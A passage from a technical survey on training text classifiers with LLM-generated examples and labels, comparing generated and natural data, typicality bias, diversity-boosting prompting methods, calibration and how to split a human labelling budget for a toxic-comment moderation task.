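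By that measure, the generator wrote more borderline answers than the pupils did. Some of these may have been hard to mark only because of their jargon, which a marker of children's work doesn't need to learn to handle. The paper mentions a further difficulty, that wrong answers can vary more than correct ones. Even a generator that gets the science right may therefore fail to reproduce what children misunderstand.

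### Model-written labels on natural text

*Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* reports the opposite experiment, which keeps the natural texts but replaces the human labels with labels from a Qwen2.5 model with either 3 or 7 billion parameters. Any drop in performance must then come from the labels. The table gives the accuracy and macro-F1 of RoBERTa students, averaged over five training runs.

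| Task | Human labels | Labels from the 3B model | Labels from the 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8 / 93.8 | 93.3 / 93.3 | 93.0 / 92.9 |
| Product categories | 96.3 / 96.2 | 66.1 / 66.6 | 92.7 / 92.9 |
| Political manifestos | 83.6 / 79.4 | 66.0 / 41.9 | 71.5 / 60.6 |
| Toxic tweets | 91.1 / 75.2 | 86.9 / 65.2 | 83.9 / 56.5 |

On toxic tweets, the 7B model's labels lowered the student's accuracy by 7 points but its macro-F1 by 19. In the paper's error analysis, both the labelling model and the student did worse on the rarer classes. The training set still contained every natural tweet, so a student can fail on rare cases without any typicality bias in its training texts. A low score on a rare class is therefore not enough to diagnose that bias.

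More data does not remove this kind of error. Let P be the label probabilities that people would give, P_S those of the labelling model, and P̂ those that the student learns. The paper divides the student's expected error into two parts:

expected error ≈ KL(P ‖ P_S) + E[KL(P_S ‖ P̂)]

Extra examples shrink the second term by bringing the student closer to the labelling model, but they don't change the first. If the labelling model labels every "tourists" comment as a remark about holidaymakers, ten thousand natural comments that use the word as a slur will only reinforce that mistake in the student. Bexte and Zesch found a similar limit with their requested labels. Increasing the number of generated answers per question from 5 to 500 still left the average score below that of always guessing the most common label.

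The labelling model's uncertainty was a poor guide to its errors. When the researchers replaced its least certain labels with human ones, accuracy fell in three of the four tasks, although macro-F1 rose in two of those three. They got better results by replacing labels that changed when the examples in the prompt changed. On toxic tweets, this raised macro-F1 from 56.5 to 74.1, close to the 75.2 from human labels.

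### Identifying details in clinical notes

Hospitals must remove names, dates, addresses and contact details from clinical notes before sharing them. In *Measuring the gap*, Cornelius and Rinaldi (2026) trained students to find these details using text fragments generated by five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. A larger model scored every fragment, and high-scoring ones became examples in the next round of prompts. The researchers tested the students on new generated fragments and on I2B2, a set of real clinical notes. For comparison, they trained other students on real legal texts and on Ai4Privacy, a synthetic dataset built by someone else using an undisclosed method. The table gives F1 scores with 20,000 training texts for the two synthetic sources and 2,800 for the legal one.

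| Detail | New fragments, tested on fragments | New fragments, tested on real notes | Ai4Privacy, tested on real notes | Legal texts, tested on real notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 0.945 | 0.430 | 0.285 | 0.120 |
| Names | 0.875 | 0.304 | 0.644 | 0.241 |
| Contact details | 0.998 | 0.103 | 0.104 | 0.000 |
| Addresses | 0.997 | 0.027 | 0.361 | 0.225 |

The student for addresses scored almost perfectly on generated fragments but missed nearly every address in real notes, so a generated test set would not have revealed this failure.

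Dates transferred best and addresses worst, which fits the idea that generators cover regular formats and miss irregular ones. An address in a clinical note can be as little as the name of a town. But the notes also differed from the fragments in other ways, including length. They averaged 859 tokens, compared with about 60 for the fragments. Students trained on Ai4Privacy found addresses and names much better, so the failure is specific to this generated set rather than true of synthetic data in general.

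No student in this study was trained on real clinical notes, so the study gives no estimate of how well natural data would have done. It does show that human writing from the wrong setting is not a safe substitute, since students trained on legal texts did worse on the notes than those trained on the new fragments for every type of detail except addresses.

Cornelius and Rinaldi also looked for properties of the data that predict the loss. Differences in word frequencies correlated most strongly with it (0.54), while capitalisation and punctuation had no consistent relation to it. This suggests that vocabulary mattered more than surface style. However, the correlation includes tests on a student's own dataset, so part of it may reflect only the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar data.

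### Confidence on generated and natural text

A student trained on generated data can match the accuracy of one trained on natural data and still behave differently. In *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used such differences to detect which classifiers had been trained on generated text. They trained hundreds of BERT and DistilBERT models to classify film reviews, news topics and spam. Some learned from natural text, and others from text by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral or ChatGLM3, alone or mixed with natural text. The researchers tried different prompts until the two kinds of classifier had comparable accuracy.

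One simple test of whether a classifier learned from generated text is to give it 200 generated texts and average the probability it assigns to the right label. A high average means it probably did. The test was right 87 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Wu and colleagues suggest that when a generator is given a label to write for, it produces texts that strongly represent that class, which makes the boundary between classes clearer. In two-dimensional plots of film reviews and news articles, the classes moved further apart as the share of generated text increased. This would be the kind of typicality bias that removes borderline cases, but the researchers did not test this explanation and had no comparison set generated without labels.

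In the two-class model, sharpened training data make a student too confident about natural comments as well. But Wu and colleagues expected classifiers trained on generated text to be less confident on natural text than those trained on natural text. A test based on that expectation was right about 74 percent of the time with 200 natural texts. The classifiers trained on generated text may therefore have relied partly on clues that natural text lacks, and not just learned a sharper version of the natural classes.

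The two effects could also occur together. A student might be unsure about ordinary natural comments because their style is unfamiliar, yet overconfident about the few that people dispute. An average over all comments would hide this. Finding the overconfidence would require comparing the probability the student gives a label on each comment with the share of judges who chose that label.

### Where generated data match or beat natural data

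The student model, BERT, scored higher when trained on generated examples than on natural ones in two of the four tasks in *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (El-Hajjami and Salinesi, 2025). The tasks involved classifying software requirements, which are statements of what a program must do or how well it must do it. GPT-4.1-nano wrote 500 requirements per label. The table compares the best of three generated sets with natural data, using an F1 score that weights each label by its frequency.

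| Task | Natural training texts | Generated training texts | F1, natural | F1, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of defect (six labels) | about 92 | 3,000 | 0.372 | 0.526 |
| Security or not | about 357 | 1,000 | 0.685 | 0.763 |
| Quality or not | about 669 | 1,000 | 0.688 | 0.609 |
| Functional or not | about 669 | 1,000 | 0.845 | 0.750 |

Training on generated data gave better results than training on natural data where natural data were scarcest. The generated data also had equal numbers of examples for every label, which the natural data did not. El-Hajjami and Salinesi regard size and balance as practical benefits of generation, and they are right for a developer with only 92 examples. But the comparison can't show that one generated requirement is as useful for training as one natural one.

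Choosing the best of three generated sets by its test score also favours the generated data. This matters more for security, where one set scored only 0.325, than for defects, where all three beat the natural set. The defects test contained only about 39 requirements, so the 15-point advantage there is rather uncertain.

The researchers made one of the three sets by automatically revising the prompt to get more varied texts. In all four tasks, this set repeated fewer phrases than the one made from the unrevised prompt, but the student's score rose in two tasks and fell in the other two. The added variety evidently wasn't always the kind the student needed.

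*Text Classification in the LLM Era* (Vajjala and Shimangaud, 2025) compared natural and generated data on four tasks in eight languages. GPT-4 and two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, each wrote a third of the generated texts. Natural data gave the best results overall, but generated data did about as well for sorting Bible sentences into six topics. Here too the generated set was larger, with 1,800 sentences per language compared with 860. The generators' training data probably also included a lot of biblical text, which would help them imitate it.

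Matching the natural data was not very hard in this task. A method designed for small samples slightly outperformed a simple classifier trained on all 860 natural sentences, even though it used just ten per topic. Each language also had only 111 test sentences.

Generated data reduced the differences in scores between languages for two of the three students. The average gap between the best and worst language fell from 29 to 17 percentage points with logistic regression and from 23 to 12 with BERT, but stayed at 17 with a fine-tuned Qwen model. A smaller gap is not necessarily an improvement, since lower scores in the best languages would also shrink it.

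Irony detection in the GPT-3.5 experiment is the only success that training set size cannot explain. With natural and generated sets of equal size, BERT scored 9.3 points higher when trained on texts that GPT-3.5 wrote after reading natural examples than when trained on natural tweets, and RoBERTa gained the same amount. Li and colleagues suggest that writing ironic tweets suits a language model because it is a creative task with few formal constraints. Alternatively, the natural tweets may have had unreliable labels, and the clearer generated examples may have been easier to learn from.

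### When clear examples teach better

A geometric example shows why clear examples can make up for unreliable labels. Suppose comments are spread evenly in all directions around a central point, and the true boundary between toxic and acceptable comments is a straight line through that point. The labeller uses a line through the same point, tilted 18 degrees from the true one. The comments between the two lines get the wrong label. They fill two 18-degree wedges, which together make up 10 percent of the circle.

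A comment is hard if its direction is within 30 degrees of the true boundary, and clear otherwise. A third of the comments are hard, and 30 percent of those have the wrong label. The clear comments are all labelled correctly. They leave a 60-degree gap around the boundary, and a student trained only on them can put its line in the middle of that gap, close to the true boundary. But any line in the gap would fit the clear comments, so if the labeller makes no mistakes, hard comments are more useful because they show where the boundary runs.

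Dohmatob and colleagues worked out this trade-off exactly for linear classifiers. They derived the thresholds of data size and label quality at which training on a selected part of the data beats training on all of it, and they confirmed the pattern on photographs. The amount of data matters because a student with few examples must first find the rough direction of the boundary, and examples close to the boundary help little with that. Ben Sorscher and colleagues similarly concluded in a 2022 analysis of data pruning that it is better to keep the easy examples when data are scarce and the hard ones when data are plentiful.

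This theory only partly supports using generated data with typicality bias, because it can justify dropping borderline comments with doubtful labels but not unusual comments with reliable labels. Someone who selects clear comments from a natural set keeps the coded slurs that every moderator recognises, but a generator with typicality bias may leave them out. The film-review results of Lago and colleagues fit this distinction, since training on the easiest third worked well with human reviews and badly with most of the generated ones.

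People can benefit from clear examples for a different reason. In 2013, the psychologists Gyslain Giguère and Bradley Love argued that people classify a new case by recalling a few similar ones more or less at random, which adds noise to their decisions. Suppose 70 percent of comments with a certain friendliness score are toxic. Someone who recalls one such comment and repeats its label will answer "toxic" 70 percent of the time, and will be right with probability

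0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

If every training comment with that score had been toxic, the same person would always answer "toxic" and be right 70 percent of the time. A model that weighs all its examples would answer "toxic" after either kind of training, so the uniform labels would not help it. In Giguère and Love's experiments, people did better on a natural mix of cases after training on an idealised mix, but standard machine classifiers did not.

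Hornsby and Love tested the idea on mammograms in 2014. One group received idealised training, learning to distinguish normal from tumorous images using only cases that earlier raters had found fairly unambiguous. The other group learned from a representative range of cases. The first group was more accurate on a test that included hard cases, but had trouble with images very unlike those in its training.

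That result needs to be tested on student models before it is applied to them. The benefit depends on a limit of human memory that most classifiers don't have, but any learner can have trouble with cases unlike its training examples.

### Isolating typicality

None of these experiments isolates typicality bias. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* isolates label errors by keeping the texts natural. Bexte and Zesch remove most label errors from generated texts, but the texts still differ from pupils' answers in length, vocabulary and content. In the other comparisons, style, variety and the mix of examples change together, often along with dataset size or label quality. The generators are also older or much smaller than the leading models of 2026, which may follow a requested label more reliably.

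The size of an accuracy loss gives some indication of its cause. In the invented survey used earlier to illustrate the measurement protocol, 19 percent of the forum's comments were atypical, borderline or both. If a skewed training set affected only those comments, it could lower a student's accuracy by at most 19 points. BERT lost 39 points on sarcastic headlines, so unless unusual headlines make up far more than 19 percent of the total, something else must have contributed.

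Typicality bias can greatly reduce a student's accuracy on atypical examples while barely changing its overall score. In the forum, 7 percent of comments were clear but atypical. If a student's accuracy on these fell from 80 to 60 percent, its total accuracy would drop by only 1.4 points.

A decisive experiment would vary the source of the texts and the mix of examples separately. It needs four training sets of, say, 5,000 comments each:

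| Training set | Source of the texts | Mix of typical, atypical and borderline comments |
|---|---|---|
| A | Forum | The forum's |
| B | Forum | The generator's |
| C | Generator | The forum's |
| D | Generator | The generator's |

With the invented figures, set A would contain 350 clear but atypical comments and 600 borderline ones. Set B would contain 100 clear but atypical comments and 250 borderline ones, with clear, typical forum comments making up the difference. All four sets would have the same share of toxic comments and be labelled by the same panel of judges. The generator would lightly rewrite the forum comments before labelling to control for style. Within each kind of comment, the researchers would match how similar the texts are to one another, so that repeated phrasing is not mistaken for a missing subtype.

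If typicality bias is the main problem, a student trained on B should do about as badly as one trained on D, and a student trained on C about as well as one trained on A. If B does as well as A, the mix of examples matters little for that task, and something else about the generated texts is causing the problem.

The test set should contain only natural comments, with separate results for typical, atypical and borderline ones. It also has to be large, because a random sample of 2,000 forum comments would include only about 140 clear but atypical ones. At 80 percent accuracy, the standard error on those is 3.4 points, so two students would have to differ by nearly 10 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Adding extra atypical comments would narrow that margin, but the researchers would then need to weight the results back to the forum's proportions when they report an overall score.

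Researchers may be unable to build Set C if the generator never writes some kinds of comment. They could still measure the effect of the mix by comparing A with B, because that comparison needs only forum comments and an estimate of the generator's proportions.

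## Ways to restore unusual and borderline examples

If a generated set lacks coded slurs or hostile jokes, an operator can change the prompt, the generator, the examples it imitates or the labels. Raising the temperature is the simplest change, but in tests by Chung and colleagues it also produced more wrong labels. Some of the other remedies make the output more varied, which mainly helps with unusual examples, and others target borderline examples directly.

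### Several answers in one request

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which changes only the prompt. The operator requests five toxic comments at once instead of one, each with a probability, and tells the model to sample them at random from the full distribution. In another version, the operator requests comments from the tails of the distribution, each with a probability below 0.10.

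The idea is that a model with mode collapse gives its most likely reply to any request. If asked for one comment, it gives a very typical one. But when it is asked for a set of comments with probabilities, its most likely reply is a distribution of comments, which should resemble the one it learned before preference training. As evidence, Zhang and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet name US states with probabilities. Averaged over ten runs, the probabilities were close to the states' frequencies in a large web corpus (KL divergence 0.12). Direct requests kept returning a few states, such as California and Texas.

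A forum's comments can differ a lot from web text, so examples that matched the web perfectly could still have the wrong share of coded slurs. The limit of 0.10 in the tail version is also odd if taken literally, because any particular comment makes up far less than a tenth of a forum's toxic comments. Yet lower limits did give more varied poems, stories and jokes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the limit seems to work as a hint to be unusual rather than as a real cutoff.

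Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on training data. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition mathematics questions per prompting method, and Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions. The researchers fine-tuned three small Qwen models on each set and tested them on three mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| How the generator received the request | GPT-4.1's questions | Gemini's questions | Both |
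|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.8 | 32.8 | 32.8 |
| One question at a time | 30.7 | 30.4 | 30.6 |
| Lists of five | 34.5 | 34.1 | 34.3 |
| Five with probabilities | 37.3 | 34.9 | 36.1 |
| Five with probabilities, over several turns | 38.2 | 36.7 | 37.5 |

Training on questions requested one at a time made the models worse than no training. Plain lists accounted for more than half of the improvement from 30.6 to 37.5. Including probabilities in the lists added another 2.7 points with GPT-4.1 but only 0.8 with Gemini.

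This test has little bearing on category boundaries, because the models learned to find the right answers to mathematics questions, not to decide whether something counts as a mathematics question. Models trained on a set with no borderline cases could have scored just as well.

### The 2026 re-test

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared verbalized sampling with a plain request to list every answer the model can think of. They measured coverage, which is the total quality score of all distinct answers divided by the highest possible score. The table gives coverage in percent after 50 answers. Some questions had a fixed set of answers, such as the countries of North America, and others were open-ended, such as a request for a joke.

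| Prompt | Llama 8B, fixed | GPT-4o, fixed | Llama 8B, open | GPT-4o, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 88.6 | 89.8 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| Plain list with probabilities | 89.8 | 84.3 | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| Verbalized-sampling wording, no probabilities | 72.0 | 68.1 | 8.9 | 7.3 |
| Verbalized-sampling wording, with probabilities | 79.2 | 68.6 | 9.1 | 7.3 |

The plain list did better than the verbalized-sampling wording in every column. Asking for probabilities lowered coverage in three of the four comparisons that used the plain list, but mostly raised it with the verbalized-sampling wording. The rest of the prompt evidently mattered more than the request for probabilities. The re-test isn't an exact replication, because Liu, Xu and colleagues asked for all possible answers instead of five.

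Newer models give a similar result. In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found that plain lists often outperformed all the earlier methods they tried. They suspect this is because they tuned the list length and collected up to 512 responses per prompt, far more than earlier studies.

Liu, Xu and colleagues found that when models gave several answers in one list, quality fell as the list went on. On one set of open-ended questions, the listed answers were also about two-thirds shorter than answers that models gave one at a time. An operator who needs comments of realistic length should therefore keep lists short and check the later items.

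### Random choices from outside the model

Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could describe a distribution much better than it could sample from one. Geng and colleagues propose a method in which the model lists the options and a random number generator chooses among them. The model first names the decisions that shape a text. For a toxic comment, these might be the target, the tone and the kind of attack. The model then lists options for the first decision, the random number generator picks one, and the model lists options for the next decision in light of that choice. After the last decision, the model writes the text.

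With Opus 4.8 on open-ended chat, about 55 responses produced this way were as varied as 256 from list prompts, counting only responses of nearly normal quality or better. The method still increased diversity when the model always chose its most probable token, so the variety did not depend on random token sampling.

The random number generator gives each option the same chance, so if the options are open insults, sneers and coded slurs, a third of the comments will be coded slurs. An operator who knows the forum's proportions can set the chances to match, for example 70, 25 and 5 percent. But a slur that the model doesn't know will never appear among the options. Geng and colleagues tested chat, fiction, image prompts and protein design, so the effect on a classifier trained on these examples is unknown.

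### Changing the generator

Fine-tuning on natural text changes the generator's probabilities directly. Skobelev and colleagues trained their four small models on human survey answers and human-written programs, adjusting only a small number of added weights. With enough examples, the median ratio of the model's collision probability to the human one came close to 1 on all three surveys. On programs, the ratio moved towards 1 for models whose output had varied too little and for those whose output had varied too much.

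They also prove a limit on the remaining error. If p is the natural distribution, q the model's and C the collision probability, then

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

Fine-tuning lowers the KL divergence on the right, so with enough data the model's diversity has to approach the natural level.

The ratio can be close to 1 even when coded slurs are ten times too rare. If a fine-tuned generator used them in 0.5 percent of toxic comments instead of 5 percent, but kept the natural proportion of insults to sneers, the ratio would be only 1.09.

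The main drawback of fine-tuning the generator is that it requires natural text. An operator who already has thousands of forum comments could have people label them, then train the student on them without using a generator. Fine-tuning makes more sense when the natural texts are confidential, as clinical notes are, or when the operator needs many more examples of a rare kind than the sample contains.

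Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, intervene much earlier, by placing short notes on topic, domain, action and named entities before each document that the base model learns from. During instruction tuning, each answer also follows a note, but the training loss excludes the notes. The model therefore learns to answer in line with a given note, without direct pressure to change which notes it writes. When the model is used, it writes a note and then an answer that matches it.

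On a story-writing test, this method closed about 85 percent of the diversity gap between a 2.5-billion-parameter base model and its instruction-tuned version. Ordinary instruction tuning reduced variety more in larger models and with more tuning examples. Most operators can't use the method because it requires annotating a pretraining corpus and training a model on it. Notes about topic might also fail to restore kinds of hostility, which would probably need their own notes.

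Another approach takes less compute and works on open models that have already been trained. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores a block of the assistant's layers to their state before instruction tuning. On questions with many correct answers, the restored models gave more varied answers than the ordinary assistants in all three model families, and most answers were still correct. The restored models kept this advantage when both used verbalized sampling, so the two methods can be combined.

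All three papers measured the variety of a generator's output. None of these results shows that a student trained on that output learns a better boundary.

### Asking for a stated class probability

More variety doesn't necessarily produce borderline comments, and when Lago and colleagues told generators to write only ambiguous texts, the instruction had no consistent effect. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2024), in *Fill In The Gaps*, made a more specific request. They trained a BERT student on natural data, then grouped its predictions on held-out data into bins by probability. Their measure of miscalibration was

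expected calibration error = Σ (share of examples in bin m) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

For every bin with a gap above 0.03, Llama 2 received the bin's texts and the student's average probability, with instructions to write three similar texts whose probability would help close the gap. In one example, the student was overconfident in giving a complaint about a noisy camera a 75 percent probability of being negative. Llama 2 then had to write texts that were 55 percent negative and 45 percent positive. One of them praised a router but called its price a bit steep.

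Llama 2 then labelled the new texts itself, and the student trained on them with a single label each. The router review was labelled "negative", without the 55 percent. The table uses 20 bins and compares students trained on natural data alone with students also trained on the generated texts. The last column shows the results of temperature scaling, which divides the student's log-odds by a number fitted to held-out data and adds no texts.

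| Task | Accuracy, natural | Accuracy, with generated | Calibration error, natural | Calibration error, with generated | Calibration error, temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints in tweets | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.058 | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| Subjective or objective | 0.955 | 0.959 | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Banking requests | 0.708 | 0.950 | 0.234 | 0.224 | 0.253 |
| Product sentiment | 0.884 | 0.896 | 0.060 | 0.049 | 0.038 |
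| Subject of a paper | 0.805 | 0.820 | 0.105 | 0.075 | 0.070 |
| Diagnosis | 0.864 | 0.867 | 0.051 | 0.046 | 0.056 |

Accuracy and calibration improved on all six tasks. The jump on banking requests is the least reliable, because that task had only 80 test examples and its results varied widely between runs.

Temperature scaling did about as well on calibration, with a lower error on two tasks, the same error on one and a higher error on three. It would exactly undo the overconfidence in the two-class model with equal spread. But it never changes which label is more probable, so it can't make the student more accurate.

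The accuracy gains are therefore the better reason to use the generated texts. However, no method in the main comparison adds ordinary generated texts, so the gains may come from having more data rather than from the stated probabilities.

### Starting from ambiguous human examples

In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) prompted GPT-3 with examples instead of a description. They drew a data map of MultiNLI, a large human-written dataset of premises and hypotheses, and took seeds from the quarter of examples with the highest variability. For each seed, they found the four examples with the same label that were closest to it in the student's internal representation. These tended to involve the same kind of reasoning, such as working out that if 1 percent of seats are empty, 99 percent are taken. GPT-3 then wrote five new examples modelled on each group.

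To filter the results, the researchers ran each new example through versions of the student saved after each epoch. They measured how much the probability of each label varied between versions, and kept the half of the examples with the largest variation on any label. This filter needs no extra training and no labels for the new examples. Two crowd workers then labelled each remaining example, and could also revise or discard it.

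The final dataset has 107,885 examples, about a quarter as many as MultiNLI. Models trained on it outperformed those trained on MultiNLI on all eight outside tests, including by 11 percent on HANS, which tests for reliance on words shared between the two sentences, and by 9 percent on Adversarial NLI. GPT-3 ran at a top-p of 0.5, which restricts sampling to the more likely words, so the variety must have come largely from the seeds.

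This is the best evidence that a generator can produce useful hard examples, but it doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty, because the new dataset also differs from MultiNLI in who wrote the texts and how the researchers filtered and labelled them. The method also depends on a large natural dataset, so the forum's operator couldn't use it to generate hostile jokes without natural ones as seeds.

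### Small edits that change the label

Another way to show a student where the boundary lies is to make the smallest edit that changes a text's label. For example, the comment "You absolute disgrace, I hope you lose every match this season" is borderline when posted under a friend's team photo. Adding "see you at dinner, love you" would make it acceptable to most moderators, and adding a threat would make it toxic.

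Adding friendly versions of the insults to the training set can help the earlier student, whose log-odds are −4 + a·h + b·r, where h is hostile meaning and r is rude wording. Open insults fixed only the sum of a and b, at 8. The friendly versions have h = 0 and r = 1, so if training brings their log-odds to −4, b must be 0 and a must be 8. The student then gives a coded slur a probability of 0.98 of being toxic, as long as it can detect the hostile meaning, even though the training set contains no coded slurs.

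Editing a text to change its label produces a pair of examples that locates the boundary between the labels. If both versions are clear, though, the pair adds no comments that moderators disagree about. The pair also works only if the edit changes the label, and a generator may make obvious edits, such as replacing "hate" with "love", that would give the label away.

### Following the student's uncertainty

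Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, adapted the generated data to the student during training. They tested the method on images. The student trains on an initial generated set until its accuracy on a small set of real images stops improving. The image generator then makes new examples that the student is unsure about, training resumes, and the cycle repeats. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the student's label probabilities:

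H = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

An image generator of this kind starts from noise and refines it in many small steps. At each step, the method also pushes the image in the direction that raises H. This avoids generating a huge set of images and discarding most of them.

On a 100-category version of the ImageNet photo collection, the method achieved higher accuracy than earlier work with 3.4 times fewer generated images and a sixth of the training steps. On the 1,000-category version, it did so with 8 times fewer images and 30 percent fewer steps.

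The method does not transfer directly to language models because they output discrete tokens, which an operator can't adjust by small amounts. The nearest equivalent is to generate many comments and keep those with high entropy, much as *WANLI* keeps examples with high variability.

Searching by uncertainty also works poorly for coded slurs. A hostile joke that the student assigns a probability of 0.5 has an entropy of 0.69, but a coded slur that the student labels acceptable with 98 percent confidence has an entropy of only 0.10, so the search misses it.

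### Whose boundary the examples follow

In explaining why hard examples help, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues assume that every label is correct. Labels are least likely to be correct near the boundary, where the generator and the moderators may disagree.

Suppose the moderators follow Hampton's curve with θ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, so that half of them call a comment toxic at a similarity of 0.5. The generator follows the same curve but with θ = 0.6, because it calls fewer rough jokes toxic. If the operator asks for a comment that is 50 percent toxic, the generator writes one at 0.6, which 84 percent of the moderators would call toxic. At 0.55, 69 percent of the moderators would call a comment toxic, but the generator's curve gives 31 percent. If the generator also supplies the labels, the student learns a boundary at 0.6.

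Relabelling with the same model, as Ba and colleagues did, can't reveal such a difference, but human labels did in *WANLI*. The filter kept equal numbers of examples for the three intended labels, so a third of the examples GPT-3 wrote were supposed to be contradictions. After crowd workers labelled them, only 15 percent of the training examples were. The workers discarded about 9 percent of all examples, too few to explain the drop even if all of those had been intended as contradictions.

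These human labels cost the most for unusual and borderline comments, where they matter most. If a share p of all moderators would call a comment toxic, an estimate of p from n moderators has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Reducing this to 10 percentage points takes two moderators for a coded slur that 98 percent would call toxic, but 25 for a joke that divides them equally. The moderators who label the slur must also know the code. Experts are therefore most useful for unusual comments, where knowledge settles the answer, while borderline comments need more moderators.

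### One label or a record of disagreement

The crowd workers for *WANLI* agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 on the examples that neither had revised. When two workers chose different labels, *WANLI* picked one of them at random, which has an advantage over a majority vote.

Suppose a forum has many comments like the joke, and 70 percent of moderators would call each of them toxic. A student that gives these comments a probability q has an average training loss of

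−[t log q + (1 − t) log(1 − q)]

where t is the share of them labelled "toxic". The loss is lowest at q = t. If each comment gets its label from one random moderator, t is about 0.70, which is correct. If five moderators vote on each comment, "toxic" wins 84 percent of the time, so the student learns 0.84. This is the same overconfidence that sharpening both classes at γ = 2 produced. With a very large panel, the student would learn a probability close to 1.

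Recording the share of votes for each comment gives the right average with less noise than a single random label. A majority vote is still reasonable if the operator needs only a yes-or-no decision, because it leaves the boundary at 50 percent.

For training, extra judgments usually help more on new comments than on comments already judged, because the student can average over similar comments. The operator needs several judgments per comment in the test set to identify the borderline comments and report results for them separately.

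### Dividing a labelling budget

Suppose the forum's operator can pay for 10,000 judgments. Half of them go to a random sample of 1,000 forum comments, with five moderators judging each. The operator uses 300 of these comments to calibrate the student and keeps the other 700 for the final test.

The other 5,000 judgments are used to label training examples, with one judgment each. In the invented survey used earlier, 7 percent of the forum's comments were clear but atypical and 12 percent were borderline. The prompt asking for variety produced 22 percent clear but atypical comments and 6 percent borderline ones. Suppose that half of the unusual comments from a generator are of a kind that people really write. A first student model, trained on generated data, can also be used to search the forum's unlabelled comments for ones where its predictions are uncertain. Suppose that 40 percent of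 those are borderline and 5 percent are clear but atypical.

| Source | Useful atypical comments per 1,000 judgments | Borderline comments per 1,000 judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Random forum comments | 70 | 120 |
| Forum comments the student is unsure about | 50 | 400 |
| Generated comments, variety prompt | 110 | 60 |

Given these figures, generated comments are the best source of unusual examples but the worst of borderline ones. The table below compares two ways to allocate the 5,000 judgments. The mixed plan uses 2,000 random forum comments, 1,000 that the student classifies with low confidence, and 2,000 generated ones.

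| Plan | Useful atypical comments | Borderline comments |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 random forum comments | 350 | 600 |
| Mixed | 410 | 760 |

The mixed plan yields 17 percent more useful atypical comments and 27 percent more borderline ones. Its proportions no longer match the forum's, so the operator should correct the student's probabilities with the 300 calibration comments. The improvement may be too small to detect. The test set contains only about 49 clear but atypical comments, so two students with around 80 percent accuracy on them would have to differ by about 16 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

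The plan depends heavily on how many of the generator's unusual comments are realistic. Generated comments supply more useful atypical examples than random forum comments only if that share is above 32 percent (7 divided by 22). At 20 percent, the mixed plan would yield 278 useful atypical comments, fewer than the 350 from random forum comments alone.

The operator can check this before spending the full amount. A first batch of 200 generated comments should contain about 44 unusual ones, and regular users of the forum can mark those that resemble comments they have seen there. If they recognise only a few, the remaining judgments should go to forum comments. The regulars can also name code words that the generator missed, such as "tourists". Searching the forum for these words will find natural examples that neither the generator nor the student's uncertainty would have supplied.
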